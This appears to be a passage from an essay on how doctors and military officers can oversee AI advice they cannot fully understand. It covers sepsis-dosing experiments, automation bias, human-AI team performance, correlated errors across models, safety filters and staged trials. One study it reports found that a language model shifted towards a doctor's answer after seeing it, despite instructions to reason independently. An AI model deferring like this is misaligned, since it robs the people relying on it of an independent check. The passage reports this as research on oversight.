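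Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing whether this helps by measuring how well patients' choices match the values they state, a method borrowed from research on leaflets and other aids for patients. For intensive care, *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* proposes software that talks through the trade-offs with the doctor. That could make the doctor's assumptions explicit, but it would not reveal what an unconscious patient wants.

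Other researchers want programs to learn priorities from what people do. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses doctors' notes, and criticises older methods that infer goals from treatment records for assuming that doctors act almost perfectly. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), the program learns from each occasion when a doctor overrules it, until its advice reflects the judgement behind the refusals. This makes sense when the doctor refuses because the program has misjudged what the patient wants. But a doctor may also refuse because a good treatment looks strange, and a program that learned from those refusals would gradually stop recommending it.

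A single score is also a problem when a program learns from many people at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) warns that such a score can reflect the majority's preferences and leave out a minority's conflicting ones. If 70 patients in 100 would choose X and 30 would choose Y, a program that learned one ranking from all of them would recommend X to everyone.

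### Proportionality in attack

The people whom a military plan puts at risk cannot set its weights, so the law sets a limit on their behalf. An attack is unlawful if the harm the attackers expect it to cause civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers call this rule proportionality and generally hold that no formula can replace the judgement it requires. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage also varies with the situation, since destroying a bridge may be decisive while an enemy army is approaching it and nearly useless a day later.

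The score for Plans A and B gives success 1,000 points whatever the objective, so a machine using it would accept 40 civilian deaths as readily for an empty barracks as for a vital bridge. Someone could set a new weight for each attack, but choosing that weight requires the judgement that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule does not settle the War College question either, because it compares harm to civilians with military advantage, and lawyers dispute how far the attackers' own safety counts as part of that advantage.

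A defender of formulas can reply that commanders already make this trade whenever they approve a strike, but don't write it down. If the weight is written down, other people can inspect it, and they might find that a headquarters had valued civilians in one district half as much as those in another. Some armed forces also set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a senior officer's approval. But that number determines who has to make the judgement, and a strike below it can still be unlawful.

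The reply is a good argument for using explicit scores to search for plans and to catch inconsistent decisions. But a commander cannot treat the highest score as proof that an attack is proportionate. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a commander who chose Plan A would have to explain why a further ten percentage points of success justified 30 more civilian deaths. Citing the program's ranking would not explain this, because the ranking depends on what somebody decided those deaths were worth.

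## Whether doctors and officers can tell good advice from bad

Giving a person the final decision protects patients and soldiers only if that person rejects bad recommendations and accepts good ones. Researchers have measured this far more often in hospitals than in armies. The experimental study closest to the sepsis doctor's problem comes from Imperial College London, and several developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote it.

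### Thirty-eight doctors on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician did an examination, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and could ask for a second opinion, normally from a senior doctor. The physician then saw an AI recommendation on a screen, chose the doses again, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

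The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and gave each physician four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system. The physicians had heard that the system did well on old records but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

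Over 228 trials, the physicians stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. These two figures make a fairer comparison than the one in the paper's abstract, which compares 92 per cent for unsafe advice with 29 per cent for safe advice. The 92 per cent includes physicians who asked for senior help without stopping the machine, but the 29 per cent does not. Physicians asked for help after 36 per cent of the safe recommendations, so the equivalent figure for safe advice is at least 36 per cent.

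Colleagues also affected the result. Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for more experienced physicians. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script that involved trying three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

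### Where the doctors looked

Each recommendation came with four explanations: the program's estimate of how much better its dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five patient readings that counted most, and the three past cases that influenced the program most. If explanations help doctors catch errors, we would expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice is dangerous.

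Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, compared how physicians looked at safe and unsafe AI advice, using the 19 physicians whose eye movements they could record. The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations.

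The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they already had in mind. This works well against extreme errors, but it would also lead a doctor to reject a better dose that was far from the usual one.

Explanations may help more when a doctor can check them against something visible. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports such a benefit for chest X-rays. A doctor can check a mark around a shadow on an X-ray by looking at the image again, but has nothing to look at when told that a certain dose lowers mortality.

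### The mysterious oracle

Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system's advice improves results on average but is occasionally wrong, and its users have no context for judging any particular recommendation. Doctors who always follow the advice will carry out its mistakes, while doctors who follow it only when they already agree will gain nothing from it. Festor and colleagues want doctors to think critically and tell new but better advice from harmful advice.

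Festor and colleagues' experiment could not show whether doctors can tell good unfamiliar advice from bad, because no recommendation was both strange and better than ordinary care. They designed the unsafe doses to look inappropriate to most clinicians, and independent specialists checked them. The physicians also worked without time pressure and made one decision per patient, so they could not adjust the dose gradually. The experiment is good evidence that doctors notice extreme doses, but its 83 per cent figure is probably too high for subtler errors on a busy ward. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing extreme doses may have inflated it.

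### What the stopping rates mean in practice

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and no hospital would knowingly use a program that bad. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop the same proportions as before:

Unsafe and stopped: 50 × 0.83 = 41.5

Safe and stopped: 950 × 0.29 = 275.5

Doctors stop about 317 recommendations, 87 per cent of which are safe, and let eight or nine unsafe ones through. The balance changes with the program's error rate:

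| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Total stopped | Share of stopped advice that was safe | Unsafe advice let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 295 | 97% | About 2 |
| 50 | 317 | 87% | 8 or 9 |
| 200 | 398 | 58% | 34 |
| 333 | 470 | 41% | 57 |

Most of the recommendations that doctors stop are safe unless more than about 26 per cent of the program's advice is unsafe. So a doctor who overrules a fairly good program is usually rejecting safe advice, even though he or she catches most of the dangerous doses.

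Stopping a safe dose harms the patient only if the doctor's own dose is worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsafe doses kill one patient in ten, and that for every 100 patients given a safe dose, one survives who would have died on the doctor's dose. If 50 in 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, the doctors' vetoes prevent about 4.2 deaths and cause about 2.8. If only ten are unsafe, the vetoes prevent about 0.8 deaths and cause about 2.9. They do more harm than good when fewer than about 3.4 per cent of the program's recommendations are unsafe. A hospital that improves its program should therefore check whether its doctors' vetoes still help patients.

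Doctors' habits also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, though some individuals still rejected half and others almost none. Patient mortality did not change.

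If the intensive care doctors became equally accepting of safe doses but still caught 83 per cent of unsafe ones, they would stop only about 156 recommendations per 1,000 at the 5 per cent error rate. But doctors who get used to approving advice may also approve more bad advice. If they caught only 60 per cent of the unsafe doses, 20 of the 50 would get through instead of eight or nine.

### Errors that look plausible

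Doctors do much worse when a machine's mistake resembles a reasonable opinion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

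A short course on AI does not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. All of them could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. Every doctor had access to the AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

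Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, in which half the cases again contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. But if the three models have learned the same conventions as doctors, their ratings may also produce a red light for advice that is unusual but right.

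Doctors can also give an AI's advice too little weight. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but access to its advice did not improve their accuracy on average, because they discounted it too heavily. Radiologists trust AI too much in some experiments and too little in others, so telling them to be more sceptical would help only with the first mistake.

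### West Point cadets

Military researchers use "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias, to mean the tendency to reject a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

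They tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with part of the picture hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the experimenters decided at random whether the advice was correct.

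In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include many trials in which the advice was correct and so could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds.

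The figures for algorithm aversion are nearly equal, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials, but they are hard to interpret. They seem to include people who were already right, received correct advice and kept their answer. If the advice was right about half the time, people would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Distrust alone cannot explain that many, since cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice without advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

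Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as for one described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or an AI. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests were good, but if they were poor, a commander who relies on a certificate of testing is as vulnerable to bad advice as the cadets were.

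The study supports some optimism about training officers, but the cadets differed from the public in more than their training. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The task also had a correct answer that people could check against a guide. A campaign plan has no such guide, and an officer who is good at spotting a misidentified aircraft may be no better than anyone else at judging a march away from the supply line.

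### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Hospitals and armies often assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

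When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent.

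Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Overruling a machine improves the results only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases they overrule. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in 20. If the program was right in 12 of those and the doctor in the other eight, the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 76. The result depends on which cases the doctor overrules, so a doctor who is less accurate than the program overall can still help, and a more accurate one can do harm.

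More capable AI has not changed the pattern. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

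Medical trials that report all three comparisons give mixed results:

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Diagnosis, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Complex sepsis treatment, 2026 | 47% | 56% | 32% |

The first row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a study in which half of 50 doctors had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but doctors who could use it did almost no better than those without it.

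Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this by changing how 70 doctors worked with the model. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then compared and criticised both answers. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82. Neither group differed significantly from the model alone, which scored 87 per cent according to the paper's results and 90 according to its abstract. In the conversations, the model also seemed to lean towards the doctor's answer once it had seen it, despite instructions to reason independently. Doctors who want an independent opinion should probably ask for it before giving their own.

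Other trials find that AI helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an assistant that worked during the consultation raised diagnostic accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. But *AI Consilium* (2026), reviewing earlier trials, notes that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone, either in diagnosis or in planning care. There is therefore good evidence that a capable model improves doctors' work, but only weak evidence that doctors improve on what the model does alone.

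### Good advice that looks wrong

The sepsis trial in the table seems to show doctors overriding bad advice from an AI program. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 critical care physicians each chose treatments for up to six difficult cases. Without AI, they chose one of the best treatments 47.1 per cent of the time. Had they always followed the program's single recommendation, they would have done so 31.8 per cent of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves did so 56.3 per cent of the time, though the gain over working unaided could be due to chance.

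Physicians did this partly by adjusting poor recommendations. They often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid but a different use of vasopressors, and these choices usually scored well. They were less discerning when they accepted a recommendation unchanged. Physicians who saw the program's exact plan chose it 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for physicians without AI, and this increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

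However, "best" meant the treatments that five experienced specialists had rated most highly, so a physician who moved an unusual but better dose closer to ordinary practice could have scored higher and treated the patient worse. The program did better than doctors on old records overall, though not in complex cases, and estimates from such records are unreliable. Nobody knows how much of the program's low score came from real mistakes.

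The same problem affects studies that measure agreement with guidelines. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors followed guidelines 50.5 per cent of the time when working alone and 70.0 per cent after seeing AI advice. The increase is useful if the doctors had forgotten a standard test or drug, but this measure would count any improvement on the guidelines as an error.

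The experiments so far cover three of the four combinations that matter:

| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | Doctors stopped 29% of safe sepsis doses | Very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly |
| Looks strange | No measurement | Doctors stopped 83% of extreme sepsis doses |

To know whether human judgement can handle unfamiliar strategies, we need evidence on whether people can tell good unfamiliar advice from bad, and that evidence is missing. Even the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had to find its strange moves themselves rather than judge whether a strange move recommended by a machine was good.

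An experiment on whether doctors and officers can tell good surprising advice from bad needs correct answers that do not depend on expert opinion. For diagnosis, researchers could collect cases that a biopsy or autopsy later settled and in which few doctors had named the right disease. They would show some doctors the correct but surprising diagnosis and others a wrong one that a separate panel found equally surprising. For treatment, they could use a randomised trial whose results contradict normal practice, and question doctors before those results become public. For officers, they could use a war game in which some odd plans win and others lose, and let the officers study each plan before accepting or rejecting it. This would measure only how well officers judge plans inside the game, but no real campaign offers a better way to determine which plans are good.

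Studies should compare how often people accept strange advice when it is right and when it is wrong. If doctors accepted 17 per cent of the bad advice, as they did with the extreme sepsis doses, and 30 per cent of the good, about 170 judgements of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each doctor judged several cases. The trial with 228 physicians was large enough.

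If doctors accepted 17 per cent of the good strange advice and 17 per cent of the bad, they would be recognising only that the advice was strange, and their vetoes would block 83 per cent of each kind. A hospital would do better to use trials of the program to decide in advance whether its strange recommendations help patients on average, and then either follow them all or switch them off.

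## Ways to test a plan without understanding it

People can sometimes be sure that a machine is right without following its reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A full-time reader spending ten seconds on each line would need more than 22 years to finish it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

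### What a computer check leaves to people

Lean's kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms of mathematics and earlier steps, so mathematicians have to trust the kernel but don't have to trust Claude. The kernel can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Users guard against kernel bugs by running a proof through several checkers written by different people. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof passed several of these checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

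People still have to check that the computer has proved the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but do not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it would pass. A true statement that differs from the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. For about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. The risk was lower for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

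A military staff could state a campaign's goal, such as taking a city by July with fewer than 2,000 dead, much as a mathematician states a theorem. But no program can check a step in the plan such as "the enemy will keep his reserves in the north", because it does not follow from axioms. Doctors can test a treatment with a randomised trial, but a trial may take years, and it shows how patients did on average, not whether a dose is right for the next patient. Commanders and doctors who cannot run a trial or wait for its result have to use weaker tests.

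### Cross-checking by several systems

Hill and Blair would let a commander act on an unexplained plan if several independently built systems give matching answers. They borrow the idea from field artillery, where a battery fires only when separate calculations of how to aim the guns agree closely enough.

Suppose three systems are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and they agree on the same wrong answer in at most that many. If they share all their errors, they can agree on a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases, and the second and third systems add nothing. For two systems, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

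P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If each system has an error rate of 10 per cent, both are wrong at the same time in 1 per cent of cases when ρ is 0 and in 10 per cent when ρ is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues showed the same claims to pairs drawn from 15 language models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. In the example, this difference would lower the rate of shared errors only from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. In the study's own data, both models accepted 8.9 per cent of the false claims in mixed pairs and 9.8 per cent in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family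 pairs.

The closest test of the three-system case comes from medicine. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 radiology questions to four groups of three models. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer to 5.9 per cent of the questions. Models in the study were wrong 26.5 per cent of the time on average, so if their errors were independent, three such models would all be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, even counting different wrong answers. When the researchers gave every model the same reference material, accuracy improved, but the rate of identical errors rose slightly, to 6.5 per cent. Three military systems that receive the same false report about the enemy could also go wrong together, however differently their developers built them.

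Adding more systems helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives:

Effective number of votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The correct answer in this experiment was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings that most people missed.

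A majority can also outvote the best system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote.

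Better models do not seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including some of the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. That 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, and if the models gave different wrong answers, their disagreement would still alert a user. But the result suggests that an army that tests its systems two at a time will underestimate how often all of them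 fail.

Human programmers can also make the same mistakes as one another, even when they work independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs developed independently to do the same job. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, and later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake. Hatton showed that using several versions could still make a system more reliable.

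When systems share errors, their agreement gives a commander less evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose one strange plan in five is sound, and each system approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 10 per cent of flawed ones. One approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 20 to 69 per cent. Three approvals raise it to 99.5 per cent if the systems' errors are independent, but only to 69 per cent if the systems always decide alike.

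Hill and Blair's test may also reject the most original plans. If each of three systems has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a brilliant plan, all three will find it less than 3 per cent of the time. A staff that wants to keep such plans should show one system's proposal to the others and ask them to find its flaws, though seeing the proposal first may bias them towards it.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, since two systems that give opposite answers to a factual question cannot both be right. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to systems that agree, by asking each one about a claim and its opposite. If two systems both accept that the northern road is quicker and that the southern road is quicker, a staff can tell that both have made a mistake without measuring the roads. In their example, two models share ten errors. The check finds the six where both models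 contradict themselves, but misses the four where both consistently hold the same false view. So a staff has good reason to stop when its systems contradict each other or themselves, but only weak reason to go ahead when they agree.

### Limits on what a system may recommend

A hospital can forbid dangerous advice without understanding why a program gives it. Some of the AI Clinician's developers took a step in this direction for their sepsis program, together with safety engineers from the University of York. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards and counted how often doctors had fallen into them in the records of a hospital database:

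| Hazard | Patient's condition | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Very low blood pressure | 54% of 29,089 records |
| Maximum vasopressor | High blood pressure | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid | Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 54% of 661 |
| Maximum fluid | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of surplus fluid and high pressure in the central veins | 37% of 9,409 |

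The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. Doctors had made a hazardous choice in 21,489 of the 984,269 records, compared with 20,079 for the original program and 18,929 for the retrained one.

The retrained program was therefore safer than the doctors by this measure, but it still recommended nearly 19,000 treatments that its developers had classed as hazardous. With the original rewards of 100 points for survival and −100 for death, an estimated gain of more than 15 percentage points in the chance of survival outweighs a 30-point penalty. Estimates based on a handful of patients can easily be wrong by that much.

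Festor and colleagues' estimates cannot show how much the added safety limits reduced the program's performance. The researchers argue that the reduction was small, because the program's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90 and stayed far above the doctors'. But on the original scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that 399 out of 400 patients survived, which is not believable for sepsis. The estimates also come from old records and have all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

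A filter that blocks hazardous advice outright would bring the count to zero, but it would also block some good care. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes keep blood pressure unusually high on purpose, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages. They also suspect that doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A sensible filter would let a doctor override it and record the reason.

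Limits on unfamiliar strategies work best when they rule out bad results rather than breaks with custom. A rule against leaving the supply line would have prevented Grant's march on Vicksburg, while a rule requiring the army always to have five days' food within reach would have allowed it, as long as the countryside could feed the troops. Either kind of rule catches only dangers that somebody has thought of. Festor and colleagues list several dangers that their four hazards leave out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

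### Shadow mode and staged trials

A hospital can run a program in shadow mode, where its output has no effect on care, to learn whether it receives the right measurements, how often it fails to produce an answer, and how often its choices differ from the doctors'. Staff can also check for impossible doses before any patient is at risk.

This test is weakest on the program's unusual advice. If the program and the doctors agree on 800 patients out of 1,000, the hospital sees how the treatment the program would have chosen worked for those 800, but not for the other 200, who received the doctors' choice instead. Another thousand patients would add more cases of the same kind without showing whether the unusual doses work.

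Someone eventually has to try an AI's unfamiliar strategies, and a hospital can do so in stages. It might first show doctors only recommendations within the range of doses they already use. If patients do no worse, a second stage could allow larger departures, with a senior doctor's agreement and a stopping rule fixed in advance. A randomised trial would follow. Small early stages can detect only common harms. If none of 20 patients suffers a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The hospital also has to decide how much of the testing to repeat after each software update, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

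Testing a plan in small steps can also mislead. If a treatment works only when the doctor gives less fluid and raises the vasopressor dose together, a cautious trial that changes one at a time may find no benefit and stop too early.

Shadow mode can give armies evidence about a planning system faster than campaign results would. During an operation, the system could make hundreds of small forecasts, such as whether a bridge will still be standing on Friday or whether an enemy unit will withdraw. Officers would record what happened and check whether events the system rated 70 per cent likely occurred about 70 per cent of the time. Poor forecasts would give them good reason to distrust the system's plans. But a system that forecasts well under ordinary plans may still be wrong about how the enemy would respond to a strange one, and shadow mode cannot test that forecast because nobody carries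 out the strange plan.

### Simulations and war games

A simulation lets a staff try the whole plan without risking anyone, but its accuracy depends on how well it models the enemy. The march around a ridge described earlier succeeds 85 per cent of the time if the enemy stays and 10 per cent if he counter-attacks. If the simulated enemy counter-attacks in one run out of ten, the march will succeed in about 77.5 per cent of runs. With 10,000 runs, chance will shift this figure by less than one percentage point. But if the real enemy counter-attacks half the time, the true success rate is 47.5 per cent, and adding more runs will not reveal the error.

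Simulations are more useful for finding out when a plan fails. For example, the march is better than the direct attack only if the chance of a counter-attack is below about 36 per cent. Intelligence officers can debate whether this enemy is likely to counter-attack even if they can't explain how the machine found the plan. The staff should also test the plan in a simulator that the planning system never trained in, since a plan that exploits a flaw in one simulator may fail in another.

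Human opponents in a war game can respond in ways that no programmer anticipated, but people play slowly, so only a few games are practical. If a plan wins eight games out of ten, its true success rate against such opponents could be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. A few games are therefore better for exposing a serious weakness than for measuring how good a plan is. In medicine, Festor and colleagues note that there is no high-quality simulator of sepsis in which to try dangerous doses.

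### Teaching people the machine's ideas

Mathematicians now have a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis but are still trying to understand it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Its main argument still rests on 13 assumptions that the guide does not prove. Because a computer has checked the proof, mathematicians can rely on the result while they learn the ideas behind it.

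People can study an unfamiliar strategy in the same way, as grandmasters did when they learned from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these lists for simple patterns that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it had searched but rejected. They kept a pattern only if a second AI program could learn it from examples and use it in new positions.

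Each grandmaster worked on three or four of these patterns, with four puzzles on each before studying AlphaZero's solutions and four new ones afterwards. The percentages that the researchers report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. Ordinary practice may explain part of the overall improvement, because no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. But the grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

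A doctor or officer who has learned an idea from a machine can use information the machine lacks to judge when the idea does not fit, and can apply it when the software is unavailable. Teaching also spreads false ideas as effectively as true ones. AlphaZero's results had already shown that it played better than the chess players who studied its ideas. But a sepsis program that had learned to withhold treatment from the sickest patients could produce equally clear examples, and doctors who studied them would treat patients worse. A hospital should test an idea on patients before teaching it.

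### Decisions that cannot be reversed

Hill and Blair also compare disagreement between systems with the way gunners correct their aim. The first shell usually misses, an observer reports where it landed, and the gunners adjust until they hit the target. This works because they can see each result and fire again. Many medical decisions also allow this kind of correction, since a doctor can change a dose within the hour and a hospital treats the next patient a day later. Shadow mode and staged trials suit such decisions because each case provides evidence for the next and an early mistake harms few people.

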